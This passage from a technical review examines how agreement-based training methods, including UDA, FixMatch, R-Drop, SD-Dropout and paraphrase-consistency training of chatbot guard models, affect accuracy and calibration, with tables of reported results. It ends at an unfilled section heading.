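The best-known result is on IMDb, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. With 20 labelled reviews, UDA reached an error rate of 4.2%, slightly better than the previous best of 4.3%, which came from a model trained on 25,000 labelled reviews. Much of this accuracy came from pretraining. Xie and colleagues started from BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and pretrained it further on the reviews themselves. Without UDA, that model had an error rate of 6.5% with the same 20 labels. UDA helped a smaller BERT without the extra pretraining much more, reducing its error rate from 18.4% to 5.5%.

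On the image dataset CIFAR-10, UDA had an error rate of 5.4% with 250 labels. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 58.8% to 68.8% with a tenth of the labels. With all the labels and 1.3 million extra unlabelled images, the gain was smaller, from 78.4% to 79.1%. Other methods soon needed fewer labels. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports an error rate of 6.5% on CIFAR-10 with only 40 labels, compared with 29% for UDA.

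Xie and colleagues reported error rates and accuracy. They did not measure calibration, on text or on images.

### Agreement without extra unlabelled text

UDA's gains could come from the agreement term or from the extra text. Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data*, came closest to separating the two. They trained BERT on ten labelled examples per class in three ways: with the labels alone, with an agreement penalty on the same examples, and with that penalty extended to the full unlabelled set. They made the corrupted copies either by back-translation or by giving each word a 30% chance of being replaced with a random one from the vocabulary.

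On three sets of reviews (IMDb, Yelp and Amazon), the penalty improved accuracy even without extra text, by 20% to 48% of the gain possible with the full unlabelled set. Random replacement matched or beat back-translation. A fourth task asks whether a treatment in a clinical trial raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. On this task, back-translation with the full unlabelled set lowered F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, by 7.5 points. Random replacement raised it by 2.5 points without extra text and by 6 points with it. The translation models had not been trained on scientific writing, which may be why their paraphrases lowered F1.

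After BERT was pretrained further on the unlabelled IMDb reviews, training for agreement on the labelled examples alone achieved 74% of the available gain, compared with 22% without this extra pretraining.

This is decent evidence that agreement helps on text, but it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the augmentation. The baseline never saw altered text, and no model learned the labels directly from the altered copies. The results also depended heavily on which examples had labels. On Amazon reviews, accuracy with the labelled-only penalty varied by 21.4 points across five labelled sets, compared with 17.8 points without it.

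Lowell and colleagues did not measure calibration either, and random replacement might harm it. If nearly a third of the words in a review are random, the model should often be less confident about whether the review is positive, but the penalty still trains it to be as confident as it was on the clean review.

### Calibration with few labels

The calibration measurements for UDA and related methods come from image classifiers tested on uncorrupted images. They show how these methods affect confidence in general, but not whether calibration holds on corrupted inputs.

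Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) retrained UDA and FixMatch, a closely related method from 2020, for *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning*. FixMatch turns the clean prediction into a hard label and uses it only if the model's confidence is at least 95%. The table gives their results on CIFAR-100. The last column gives estimated mean confidence, calculated by adding accuracy and ECE, as for DiGN.

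| Method | Labels | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDA | 400 | 44.0% | 49.1% | 93% |
| UDA | 4,000 | 72.9% | 18.5% | 91% |
| UDA | 10,000 | 77.3% | 15.3% | 93% |
| FixMatch | 400 | 56.4% | 36.6% | 93% |
| FixMatch | 4,000 | 74.2% | 18.3% | 93% |
| FixMatch | 10,000 | 78.1% | 14.7% | 93% |

The confidence of a network trained with UDA barely depends on how much it has learned. With four labels per class, the network was wrong more often than right, yet about as confident as with 100 labels per class. These networks are therefore well calibrated only where they are nearly always right. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, ECE was only 5.0%, mainly because accuracy was 94.3%.

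*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with FixMatch. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch's ECE was 35.9%, 21.2% and 15.7% with 4, 25 and 100 labels per class, and the estimated confidence was again between 91% and 93%. Ordinary supervised training on all the labels gave an ECE of 6.8%. That network was only 3.5 points more accurate than FixMatch with 100 labels per class, so accuracy alone can't explain the 9-point difference in ECE.

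A fairer comparison is with a supervised network that has the same few labels, and here the studies disagree. In *Do not trust what you trust* (Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues, 2024), FixMatch and two similar methods were more accurate than the supervised baseline on CIFAR-100 but worse calibrated. In *CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025), FixMatch was better calibrated than the supervised baseline on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 23.4% compared with 34.0%. *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* has no such baseline. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021) tested a simpler method, which trains a network, uses it to label the unlabelled images and then trains on everything. This improved calibration on two image datasets and worsened it on two others.

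Differences in initial calibration may explain some of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and their baseline was 34 points overconfident, which left a lot of room for improvement. FixMatch raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 68.7%, which accounts for most of the fall in ECE. Mishra and colleagues used pretrained vision transformers, which tend to be better calibrated from the start. The experiments also differ in their unlabelled data, because Bae and colleagues included images from unknown classes.

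The evidence that sharpening causes the high confidence is weak. Loh and colleagues varied the sharpening temperature τ in a modified UDA, described below, with 400 labels on CIFAR-100. ECE was 34.4% at τ = 0.4 and 33.4% without sharpening, and the estimated confidence stayed between 92% and 93%. Perhaps the network becomes overconfident by fitting its few labels, and training for agreement then spreads that confidence to the unlabelled images. They did not test this explanation, and their modification could have hidden some of the effect of sharpening.

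### Overconfident targets and their repairs

Training can reinforce a mistaken target. If the model labels a clean photograph of a wolf as a dog, with enough confidence to pass the mask, the penalty trains it to predict "dog" on the corrupted copy too. This tends to raise its confidence in the wrong label on the clean photograph as well. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Loh and colleagues saw it in both UDA and FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels. After a good start, confidence kept rising while test accuracy fell, and a growing share of the accepted targets were wrong. They report ECE from around the most accurate point of each run, so calibration could be worse in a network trained to the end.

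The mask can't prevent this if confidence is unreliable. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the targets that pass a 95% threshold. Rahman and colleagues found that FixMatch was still training on wrong labels for more than 13% of the unlabelled CIFAR-100 images late in the run. Fewer than 65% of its predictions with over 90% confidence were right.

Loh and colleagues replaced the filter. They made the network's last layer Bayesian, averaged many predictions from it, and accepted a target only if those predictions varied little. They also sharpened the targets less, with τ = 0.9. With 400 labels, these changes cut UDA's ECE from 49.1% to 31.0% and raised accuracy from 44.0% to 59.7%. The network's confidence was still about 90%, so nearly all the improvement in calibration came from accuracy. *CoVar* (2026) selects targets using both the top probability and how the remaining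 probability is spread over the other classes.

Hard targets create a further problem even when the filter works. Mishra and colleagues point out that once the clean and corrupted predictions have the same top class, FixMatch's loss is −ln of the corrupted copy's top probability, so the network can lower it only by becoming more confident. After some training, the two predictions agreed on more than 80% of the accepted examples. Mishra and colleagues add a penalty on those examples when the top logit exceeds any other by more than a set margin. With 200 labels on CIFAR-100, this reduced FixMatch's ECE from 27.8% to 21.6% and its error rate from 31.3% to 27.6%.

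*Credal Self-Supervised Learning* removes the pressure differently, by accepting a range of predictions as correct. Leaving aside an adjustment for class frequencies, if the clean prediction is 85% dog, the loss on the copy is zero for any prediction of at least 85% dog. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, ECE was 3.2%, compared with 8.7% for FixMatch. The error rate was also almost 5 points lower, so most of this gain may again be due to accuracy. With 4,000 labels, the difference in ECE was less than a point.

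Mixup lowers confidence more directly. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* found that adding it to the final training stage improved calibration on all four datasets. Rahman and colleagues refined mixup by blending labelled images that are easy for the network with unlabelled ones that are hard for it, and vice versa. With 25 labels per class on CIFAR-100, this reduced FixMatch's ECE from 21.2% to 12.7%, while accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Blending images at random achieved most of this reduction, with an ECE of 14.8% and a slightly lower error rate. With four labels per class, the guided version reduced ECE only from 35.9% to 35.4%.

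Bae and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch between confidence and accuracy directly. They argue that temperature scaling after training comes too late, because the network has already learned from the wrong targets. Their method compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on labelled validation images throughout training. If predictions at around 95% confidence are right only 70% of the time, a labelled training example at that confidence gets a target of 70% for its correct class. The network also learns a temperature, and the mask uses the corrected confidence. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 2.5%, compared with 23.4% for FixMatch, and accuracy was 3.6 points higher. The accuracy gain explains only a small part of the drop in ECE, so confidence must also have fallen by about 17 points.

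It worked less well on Tiny-ImageNet, where ECE was still 18.9%. A method based on mixup reached 12.0% there, though with lower accuracy. The approach also needs enough labelled validation images to estimate accuracy at each level of confidence, which is a drawback when unlabelled data is being used because labels are scarce.

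## R-Drop: agreement between two dropout passes

R-Drop runs the same clean input through the model twice, and dropout makes the two predictions differ. UDA and the image methods instead compare the model's predictions for a clean input and an altered copy. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) used R-Drop mainly on language tasks such as translation and text classification.

The noise comes from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, as in the pseudo-ensembles of Bachman and colleagues. Each random choice, called a mask, leaves a slightly different submodel. Dropout switches off 10% of units in most of these language models and 30% in the smaller translation models. Because any unit may be switched off, the network can't rely too heavily on a few of them, which reduces overfitting. After training, people normally turn dropout off and use the full network.

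### One training step

At each step, the program does four things:

1. It puts every labelled example into the batch twice.
2. It runs the doubled batch through the network with a different mask for each copy, which gives two predictions, p₁ and p₂.
3. It computes the cross-entropy of both predictions with the label.
4. It adds half the symmetrised KL between them, multiplied by the penalty weight α, and updates the parameters.

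loss = −ln p₁(y | x) − ln p₂(y | x) + α · ½[KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)]

If the two submodels assign probabilities of 90% and 60% to the correct class, their cross-entropies add up to 0.62, and half the symmetrised KL is 0.27. With α = 1, the total loss is 0.89. With α = 5, the penalty alone is 1.34, more than twice the summed cross-entropies. The penalty pulls both predictions towards each other because there is no stop-gradient. Since the loss has two supervised terms, one for each pass, α = 5 corresponds to a weight of 2.5 in a loss with one supervised term.

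The best value of α varies by task. Liang and colleagues used 5 for translation and 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0 for the tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. On German-to-English translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, was 36.05 at α = 1, 37.25 at α = 5 and 36.95 at α = 10. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.5% at α = 0.5 to 82.3% at α = 1.5.

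An R-Drop training step took about 10 milliseconds, against 9 for ordinary training with a doubled batch. Most people would instead compare R-Drop with ordinary training on the original batch, which processes half as many inputs per step, so the extra time would be larger than the difference Liang and colleagues call negligible. R-Drop also takes longer to reach its best result. When its batch was halved to offset the duplication, both methods had a BLEU score of about 35 after 90 minutes, and R-Drop kept improving to 36.4 after 300 minutes.

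### The gap between training and use

Liang and colleagues justify R-Drop by a mismatch in ordinary dropout. Training minimises the average loss of the submodels, but the full network makes the predictions afterwards. If the submodels all agree, the full network should behave much as they do. Their proposition states this for a linear model with normalised weights. If the average KL between two random submodels is at most ε, then

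|loss of the full model − average loss of the submodels| ≤ c√ε

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, so halving the bound requires cutting the KL to a quarter. The constant c depends on how steeply the loss and the probabilities change with the class scores, and Liang and colleagues give no value for it.

The proposition covers one linear layer followed by a softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, whereas BERT-base has 12 nonlinear layers. The proof also assumes that the probabilities determine the class scores, which isn't strictly true because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Even if the bound holds, it limits only the difference between two losses, so the full model and its submodels could be equally overconfident.

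In *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016) had already proved a bound on the distance between a full deep network's output and the average output of its submodels. The bound depends on how much each layer can amplify a change, multiplied by the share of units that dropout keeps. If this product is below 1, the bound levels off as layers are added, but if it is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. The argument for R-Drop is therefore plausible for a deep language model, but it has no useful guarantee.

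### Results in 2021

| Model and task | Ordinary training | R-Drop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, average over eight GLUE tasks | 82.85 | 84.06 |
| RoBERTa-large, average over eight GLUE tasks | 88.93 | 89.73 |
| Transformer, German-to-English translation (BLEU) | 34.64 | 37.25 |

The GLUE gains may be slightly overstated, because Liang and colleagues adjusted α for each task and reported results on the development sets. In *ROSE*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) repeated four of the tasks with RoBERTa-large and five random seeds. They found an average gain of 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 on the same tasks in the original results.

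For translation, Liang and colleagues ran an ablation that the image studies lacked. They removed the KL penalty and kept everything else, including the duplicated examples and the supervised loss on both copies. BLEU was 34.93 without the penalty, so the penalty accounts for 2.3 of the 2.6 points of improvement. This is strong evidence that the penalty itself improves translation.

Liang and colleagues did not measure calibration on any task. The closest measure they reported is perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per word, which fell from 26.6 to 24.9 for a language model tested on Wikipedia articles. NLL therefore fell by about 0.07 per word, which could come from better predictions, better calibration or both. In translation, R-Drop also lowered the loss on held-out text and brought it closer to the training loss. This is mildly encouraging for calibration, since overfitting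 often makes networks overconfident.

The formula alone doesn't determine whether confidence will rise or fall. AugMix can produce unrecognizable copies that lower confidence on the clean image, but R-Drop makes both predictions on a recognizable input, so both can approach 100% and bring the penalty to zero. The earlier argument about small noise also applies to dropout, so with two classes the penalty alone would raise confidence that is above about 92% and lower confidence that is below it.

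### Typing errors and rewording

R-Drop's loss compares predictions for the same sentence under two dropout masks, not predictions for a sentence and a misspelled or reworded version of it. Dropping random units throughout the network is different from changing the input in one place, as a typo does. For example, misspelling "excellent" as "excelent" can make a language model split the word into different tokens. A model could give the same prediction for the correct spelling under every mask and a very different one for the misspelling. R-Drop therefore doesn't train for the agreement between clean and corrupted inputs that would keep a calibrated model calibrated on corrupted text.

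R-Drop could still help indirectly, by making the model more accurate or less sensitive to small changes in general. Results on images suggest that this benefit is unreliable. SD-Dropout (Lee and colleagues) also penalises disagreement between two dropout predictions. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C only from 47.5% to 48.3%, a smaller gain than on clean images. Accuracy improved on nine types of corruption but fell on the other six, including all three kinds of pixel noise.

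In *Bi-SimCut*, Gao, He and colleagues (2022) replaced random words in German sentences and measured the BLEU score of the English translations. Their own method, SimCut, blanks out random words in one copy of each training example and penalises disagreement with the clean copy.

| Training | Clean text | 5% of words replaced | 10% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.99 | 30.38 | 25.70 |
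| Random word replacement, no penalty | 35.67 | 31.54 | 27.24 |
| R-Drop | 37.30 | 32.27 | 27.19 |
| SimCut | 37.81 | 33.16 | 27.93 |

R-Drop beat ordinary training throughout, but its lead shrank from 2.3 points on clean text to 1.5 at the highest level of damage. Training on text with randomly replaced words, with no penalty, scored 1.6 points below R-Drop on clean text but matched it at 10% damage. R-Drop therefore seems to do better on damaged text because it translates better in general, not because it resists the damage.

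Jiang and colleagues tested R-Drop on AdvGLUE, which contains GLUE examples altered by 14 kinds of attack to mislead models. Averaged over four two-class tasks, R-Drop raised the accuracy of RoBERTa-base from 24.8% to 31.4%, but two thirds of that gain came from one task. With RoBERTa-large, accuracy was 55.4% without R-Drop and 55.2% with it. SMART, which penalises changes in the prediction when the input representation shifts slightly, reached 35.3% with RoBERTa-base and 60.0% with RoBERTa-large. These attacks are much harsher than ordinary typing errors, but the results fit the view that a model should be trained on altered inputs if it will have to handle them.

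Neither study measured confidence. To show that R-Drop improves calibration on corrupted text, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the KL term, then measure accuracy and ECE on clean sentences and on misspelled and paraphrased versions that keep the same labels. Adding a third model, trained with the KL penalty applied to altered text, would show whether dropout noise is an adequate substitute for altering the text.

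### Calibration with SD-Dropout

Lee and colleagues did measure calibration, though on clean images. SD-Dropout is simpler than R-Drop. It applies dropout only just before the last layer, and it computes the supervised loss on a prediction made without dropout. Besides adding it to ordinary training, Lee and colleagues combined it with four methods that already train for some other kind of agreement. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

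| Existing training | Accuracy, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 74.8% to 77.0% | 12.0% to 7.5% |
| Agreement between distorted copies of an image | 76.8% to 77.1% | 6.7% to 3.4% |
| Agreement between images of the same class | 77.3% to 77.4% | 6.8% to 4.6% |
| Agreement between deep and shallow layers | 77.2% to 77.7% | 11.7% to 5.6% |
| Agreement between two networks | 78.9% to 78.8% | 5.8% to 3.9% |

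In the last four rows, accuracy changed by at most half a point while ECE fell by 1.9 to 6.1 points. Higher accuracy can't explain the drop in ECE, so SD-Dropout must have changed the networks' confidence, almost certainly by lowering it. The second row suggests that dropout noise can improve calibration even when a network already trains on altered copies.

The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because the baselines had no dropout. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024) tested dropout without an agreement penalty, in a method that fine-tunes a language model through small added matrices, and reports consistently lower ECE on several GLUE tasks. Lee and colleagues compared SD-Dropout with standard dropout only on accuracy. On a set of bird photographs, standard dropout raised accuracy from 53.8% to 64.6%, and SD-Dropout reached 66.6%, so dropout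 alone gave most of the gain. On CIFAR-100, dropout alone gave only 0.6 points of the 2.2-point gain in accuracy.

They also compared KL directions only on accuracy. On the bird photographs, accuracy was 65.4% with the gradient through KL's second argument alone, 63.8% with the gradient through the first alone, and 66.6% with both. On dog photographs, all three versions scored between 69.6% and 69.8%. Gao and colleagues found a similar benefit from using both gradients in translation, where a stop-gradient on the clean prediction lowered SimCut's BLEU score from 37.81 to 36.91. Using both gradients seems better for accuracy, but these results don't show which choice gives better calibration.

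### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout estimates a model's uncertainty by leaving dropout on after training. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the same input through the network many times with different masks, average the outputs to get the prediction, and treat their spread as a sign of uncertainty. R-Drop trains the network to make that spread small.

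The entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the passes plus the disagreement between them, which for two passes is their JS divergence. If the passes predict 90% and 60%, disagreement accounts for 0.063 of the total entropy of 0.562. If R-Drop moves both predictions to 75%, the disagreement falls to zero, but the total is still 0.562. Someone who looked only at the spread between passes would conclude that the model had become certain, even though its confidence and total uncertainty hadn't changed.

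With many passes, the average disagreement is at most the average of R-Drop's KL term before multiplication by α, because a prediction's KL from the mean of all the passes is at most its average KL from the individual passes. If the KL term averages 0.02 on a set of inputs, the disagreement on those inputs averages at most 0.02, whether or not the answers are right.

Shrinking the spread between dropout passes would do no harm if it happened only on familiar inputs, because unfamiliar ones would then stand out more. Lee and colleagues make this argument for SD-Dropout, and their results are mixed. They set a detector to accept 95% of CIFAR-100 images and tested it on four unfamiliar image sets. With SD-Dropout, the average share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted fell from 79.0% to 70.0%. But on photographs of house numbers, a measure of how well the detector separates unfamiliar images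 from CIFAR-100 images across all thresholds fell from 82.9% to 79.1%. These results don't test Monte Carlo dropout, because the detector used the network's ordinary output rather than the spread between dropout passes.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Monte Carlo dropout on a network trained with R-Drop. A good test would train networks with and without the KL term and compare how much their predictions vary across dropout passes, both on right and wrong answers and on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

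The spread of predictions across dropout passes is a doubtful guide to uncertainty even without R-Drop. *RBUE* (2021) notes that the passes seem too strongly correlated and greatly underestimate the variance, which an agreement penalty would probably worsen. In *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025), the estimated uncertainty stayed roughly constant as inputs moved away from the training data, when it should have grown. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds that the estimates depend heavily on the dropout rate and are less well calibrated than those of ensembles. Anyone who needs uncertainty estimates with R-Drop would probably do better with an ensemble of separately trained networks, since the penalty doesn't force those networks to agree with one another.

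## Calibration evidence for text classifiers

The original UDA and R-Drop experiments did not measure calibration, so the evidence on how agreement training affects a text classifier's confidence comes from other experiments. They cover random word edits without an agreement penalty, agreement penalties tested on clean text, and safety filters trained to give the same answer to paraphrases.

### Random word edits without a penalty

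*Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on three datasets. TREC contains six types of questions, SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and 20 Newsgroups contains articles on 20 topics.

The experiments used three methods to alter the training text. Synonym replacement swaps a few words for synonyms. EDA ("easy data augmentation") also deletes, inserts and reorders random words. AEDA only inserts punctuation marks at random places. All three were used as plain augmentation, with no agreement penalty. The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over five runs, for training on a tenth of the data and on all of it.

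| Training text | TREC, 10% | SST-2, 10% | 20 Newsgroups, 10% | TREC, all | SST-2, all | 20 Newsgroups, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.08 | 7.42 | 11.37 | 2.41 | 4.13 | 9.51 |
| Synonym replacement | 3.37 | 7.22 | 10.54 | 2.19 | 3.48 | 9.31 |
| AEDA | 4.68 | 6.69 | 11.49 | 2.35 | 3.70 | 9.85 |
| EDA | 2.83 | 5.01 | 10.52 | 1.87 | 2.95 | 8.69 |

EDA lowered ECE in all six tests, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Inserting punctuation was less reliable. With a tenth of the data, it raised ECE on two of the three datasets, though only very slightly on 20 Newsgroups.

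EDA improved calibration by lowering RoBERTa's confidence. With a tenth of the data, it reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points on TREC and 20 Newsgroups and raised it by 0.3 points on SST-2. If RoBERTa was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell by 1.4 to 2.1 points. Random edits probably make the training texts harder to memorise, which would limit overconfidence.

Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that EDA produces more varied sentences, which lie closer to the test sentences in RoBERTa's internal representation. Their measurements only partly support this. On TREC, AEDA's sentences were slightly closer to the test set than EDA's, yet AEDA made calibration worse.

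The benefit was also smaller with BERT. On a tenth of the data, EDA lowered BERT's ECE by only 0.1 to 0.6 points, and accuracy on TREC fell by 1.5 points. Changing the loss could improve calibration more than changing the text. On 20 Newsgroups, RoBERTa's ECE fell to 6.57% when Kim and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the Brier score and added label smoothing.

All of these tests used unedited text from the same dataset as the training text. They show that training on text with word edits can improve calibration on clean text, but they don't show whether the model stays calibrated on text with typing errors.

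### Penalties tested on clean text

The best evidence on an agreement penalty for BERT comes from virtual adversarial training. For each text, this method finds the small change to the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) that most alters the prediction, and penalises the difference between the predictions before and after the change. *SMART* (2019) uses the same kind of penalty when fine-tuning language models, and also keeps each update small.

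*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses virtual adversarial training as a baseline. The candidate sizes of the embedding change come from SMART. The table gives ECE in per cent on clean test text, averaged over five runs.

| Test set | BERT | With virtual adversarial training | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
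| 20 Newsgroups, 15 topics | 9.24 | 9.07 | 4.42 |
| 20 Newsgroups, all 20 topics | 11.61 | 11.28 | 8.17 |
| Web of Science, 100 subjects | 6.81 | 7.27 | 3.63 |
| Web of Science, all 134 subjects | 6.74 | 6.76 | 4.43 |
| Yahoo questions, 8 topics | 10.11 | 10.96 | 5.18 |
| Yahoo questions, all 10 topics | 10.54 | 7.92 | 4.24 |
| Mean | 9.18 | 8.88 | 5.01 |

The penalty hardly changed calibration on five of the six test sets, and made it slightly worse on three of those five. The only large improvement was on the full Yahoo set, where ECE fell by 2.6 points. On eight of the same ten Yahoo topics, ECE rose by almost a point, so the improvement on the full set may be due to chance. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the other results, because Kong and colleagues chose the setting with the best ECE on held-out data.

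This fits the earlier result that, with two classes, an agreement penalty with small noise can raise confidence that is already above about 92%. BERT's mean confidence on the 15-topic test was probably about 97%, though the threshold is only a rough guide with 15 classes. Penalizing confidence directly, by rewarding uncertain predictions during training, lowered mean ECE to about 4.5%.

Kong and colleagues also tested text from unfamiliar topics and datasets, where a model should be unsure. In five of six tests, virtual adversarial training made such text easier to detect from the model's low confidence. The largest gain was from 21.7 to 29.6 on a 100-point detection score, but training with the direct penalty on confidence scored 47.0 in the same test.

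*From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024) presents JACHESS, which penalises sensitivity to input changes through the first and second derivatives of each layer's output with respect to the word embeddings. JACHESS doesn't compare two predictions, but it is closely related to agreement training, because a penalty for disagreement under very small noise also acts on derivatives. The JACHESS penalty needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled text.

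Jukić and Šnajder tested the method on GLUE with BERT and four larger models. The average Brier score on six two-class tasks fell from 0.213 to 0.184 for BERT, and from 0.167 to 0.089 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, but better accuracy probably doesn't explain all of LLaMA-2's improvement. Its error rate fell by at most 37% on the three tasks they scored by accuracy, while its average Brier score across all six tasks fell by 47%.

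Jukić and Šnajder also corrupted up to 20% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Corrupting 20% lowered BERT's average GLUE score by 8.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 5.4 points with JACHESS. JACHESS therefore made BERT more robust, but they measured only predictive performance on the corrupted text, not calibration.

In *Making Pre-trained Language Models both Task-solvers and Self-calibrators*, Chen, Wang and Ji (2023) use a KL penalty between a text and its word-edited copy, though for an unusual purpose. They trained the language model T5, as a second task, to label its own predictions true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. To get more examples of wrong predictions, they edited texts that the model had misclassified, using the same four kinds of edit as EDA.

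Adding the edited texts as ordinary training examples had little effect or did harm, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the quality and variety of the edits. They therefore used the edited texts only in a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1. On Amazon reviews, the full method widened the gap in average confidence between right and wrong predictions from 15 to 42 points. Other parts of the method contributed to that gap, and a model can have a wide gap and still be badly calibrated. Chen and colleagues did not measure ECE because they were interested in relative confidence.

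Nobody appears to have published an ECE for R-Drop, UDA or SMART on a text classifier, whether on clean or altered text.

### Guard models trained on paraphrases

Guard models check a chatbot's replies for harmful content and give each reply a probability of being safe. That probability can depend heavily on wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give an example in which "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 98% and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 41%. They trained six open guard models to score paraphrases more consistently:

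1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, rewords each reply several times. The same model then discards any rewording that it judges to have changed the meaning.
2. The guard model scores the remaining versions.
3. The program combines the scores into a single target.
4. Training moves each score towards the target.

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − t|

Here pᵢ is the score of version i, n is the number of versions, and t is the target. With two classes, the absolute difference equals the total variation distance between the two predictions, because ½(|pᵢ − t| + |pᵢ − t|) = |pᵢ − t|. The loss therefore measures the gap between the probabilities directly, but its gradient is small for confident mistakes. If a version scores 1% and the target is 90%, the gradient with respect to its logit has a magnitude of only 0.01, compared with 0.89 for KL(target‖prediction).

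Without a loss for the correct label, the scores could drift towards a single value. This drift is limited because the models have already learned to recognise harmful replies and the fine-tuning changes only a small number of added parameters.

The choice of target also matters. Pinneri and Louizos tried the mean and the median, then designed a "skew-aware" rule that converts the scores to logits and checks whether their middle half is lopsided. The target is the 25th percentile if high scores stretch the distribution upwards, the 75th if low scores stretch it downwards, and the 40th if it is roughly symmetric. For five versions that score 20%, 25%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the mean is 45%, the median is 30% and the skew-aware target is 25%.

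Calibration was measured on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot replies with human safety labels. The table's last column gives accuracy before and after training with the skew-aware target.

| Guard model | ECE before | ECE, mean target | ECE, skew-aware target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 28.3% | 26.2% | 18.5% | 68.7% to 72.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 25.6% | 22.9% | 18.3% | 72.5% to 74.5% |
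| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7% | 13.7% | 8.9% | 79.9% to 79.8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 10.1% | 12.7% | 80.8% to 82.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3% | 44.4% | 42.3% | 48.0% to 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3% | 46.4% | 44.4% | 47.7% to 49.1% |
| Average | 27.3% | 27.3% | 24.2% | 66.3% to 67.9% |

Pinneri and Louizos report reductions in ECE of up to 40%, but the largest reduction in the table is 35%, and the average ECE fell by 11%. They also write that the Granite models kept their good calibration, but the smaller model's ECE nearly doubled and the larger model's rose by almost half.

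Lower confidence explains most of this pattern. The LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models were badly overconfident, with a mean confidence of roughly 96% to 98%. Training lowered it by about 3 to 6 points and raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points, so ECE fell. The Granite models were only slightly overconfident before training. Afterward, their best-fitting temperatures were 0.75 and 0.57, and a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so they had become underconfident. As with image networks, the training improves calibration in overconfident models but worsens it in models that are already well calibrated.

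Temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, gave a lower ECE than paraphrase training on all six models, although the difference was less than a point for the two LLaMA Guards. The fitted temperature hit its upper limit of 5 on four of the models, so a higher limit might have lowered ECE further. Using both methods gave the lowest ECE on five of the six models, and an ECE of about 12% on LLaMA Guard. Unlike temperature scaling, paraphrase training needs no labels. Neither method makes ShieldGemma reliable, as it is right less than half the time on this two-class test.

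### Agreement can improve without calibration

Pinneri and Louizos's comparison of targets is evidence against their conclusion that consistency and calibration are closely connected. They counted a label flip when at least one paraphrase of a reply scored on the other side of the 50% threshold. For replies with scores between 25% and 75%, the average flip rate after training with the mean target was 14% for the larger models and 3% for the smaller ones, compared with 29% and 32% with the skew-aware target. The mean target thus produced much more agreement on these replies but left average ECE unchanged at 27.3%.

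It also lowered average accuracy, by 0.7% of its original value for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Pinneri and Louizos found that it raised scores, so the models' predictions were consistent partly because they classified more replies as safe. For some models, no reply scored below 25% after training. This is a mild form of the collapse that a label loss would discourage.

The predictions a model is trained to agree with probably affect its calibration more than the amount of agreement does. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021) provide separate evidence in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on GLUE tasks with a KL term that pulled its predictions towards those of a teacher, such as an ensemble of temperature-scaled models, whereas in ordinary agreement training the model is its own teacher. Better-calibrated teachers tended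 to produce better-calibrated students, even when the teachers' accuracy was similar.

The guard-model experiment also did not measure whether calibration carries over to new wording, which would be the most direct test of agreement training. Pinneri and Louizos measured ECE on the original BeaverTails replies and flip rates on paraphrases of other replies. They could have paraphrased the BeaverTails replies, checked that the labels still applied, and measured ECE on the paraphrases.

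### Label flips and temperature scaling

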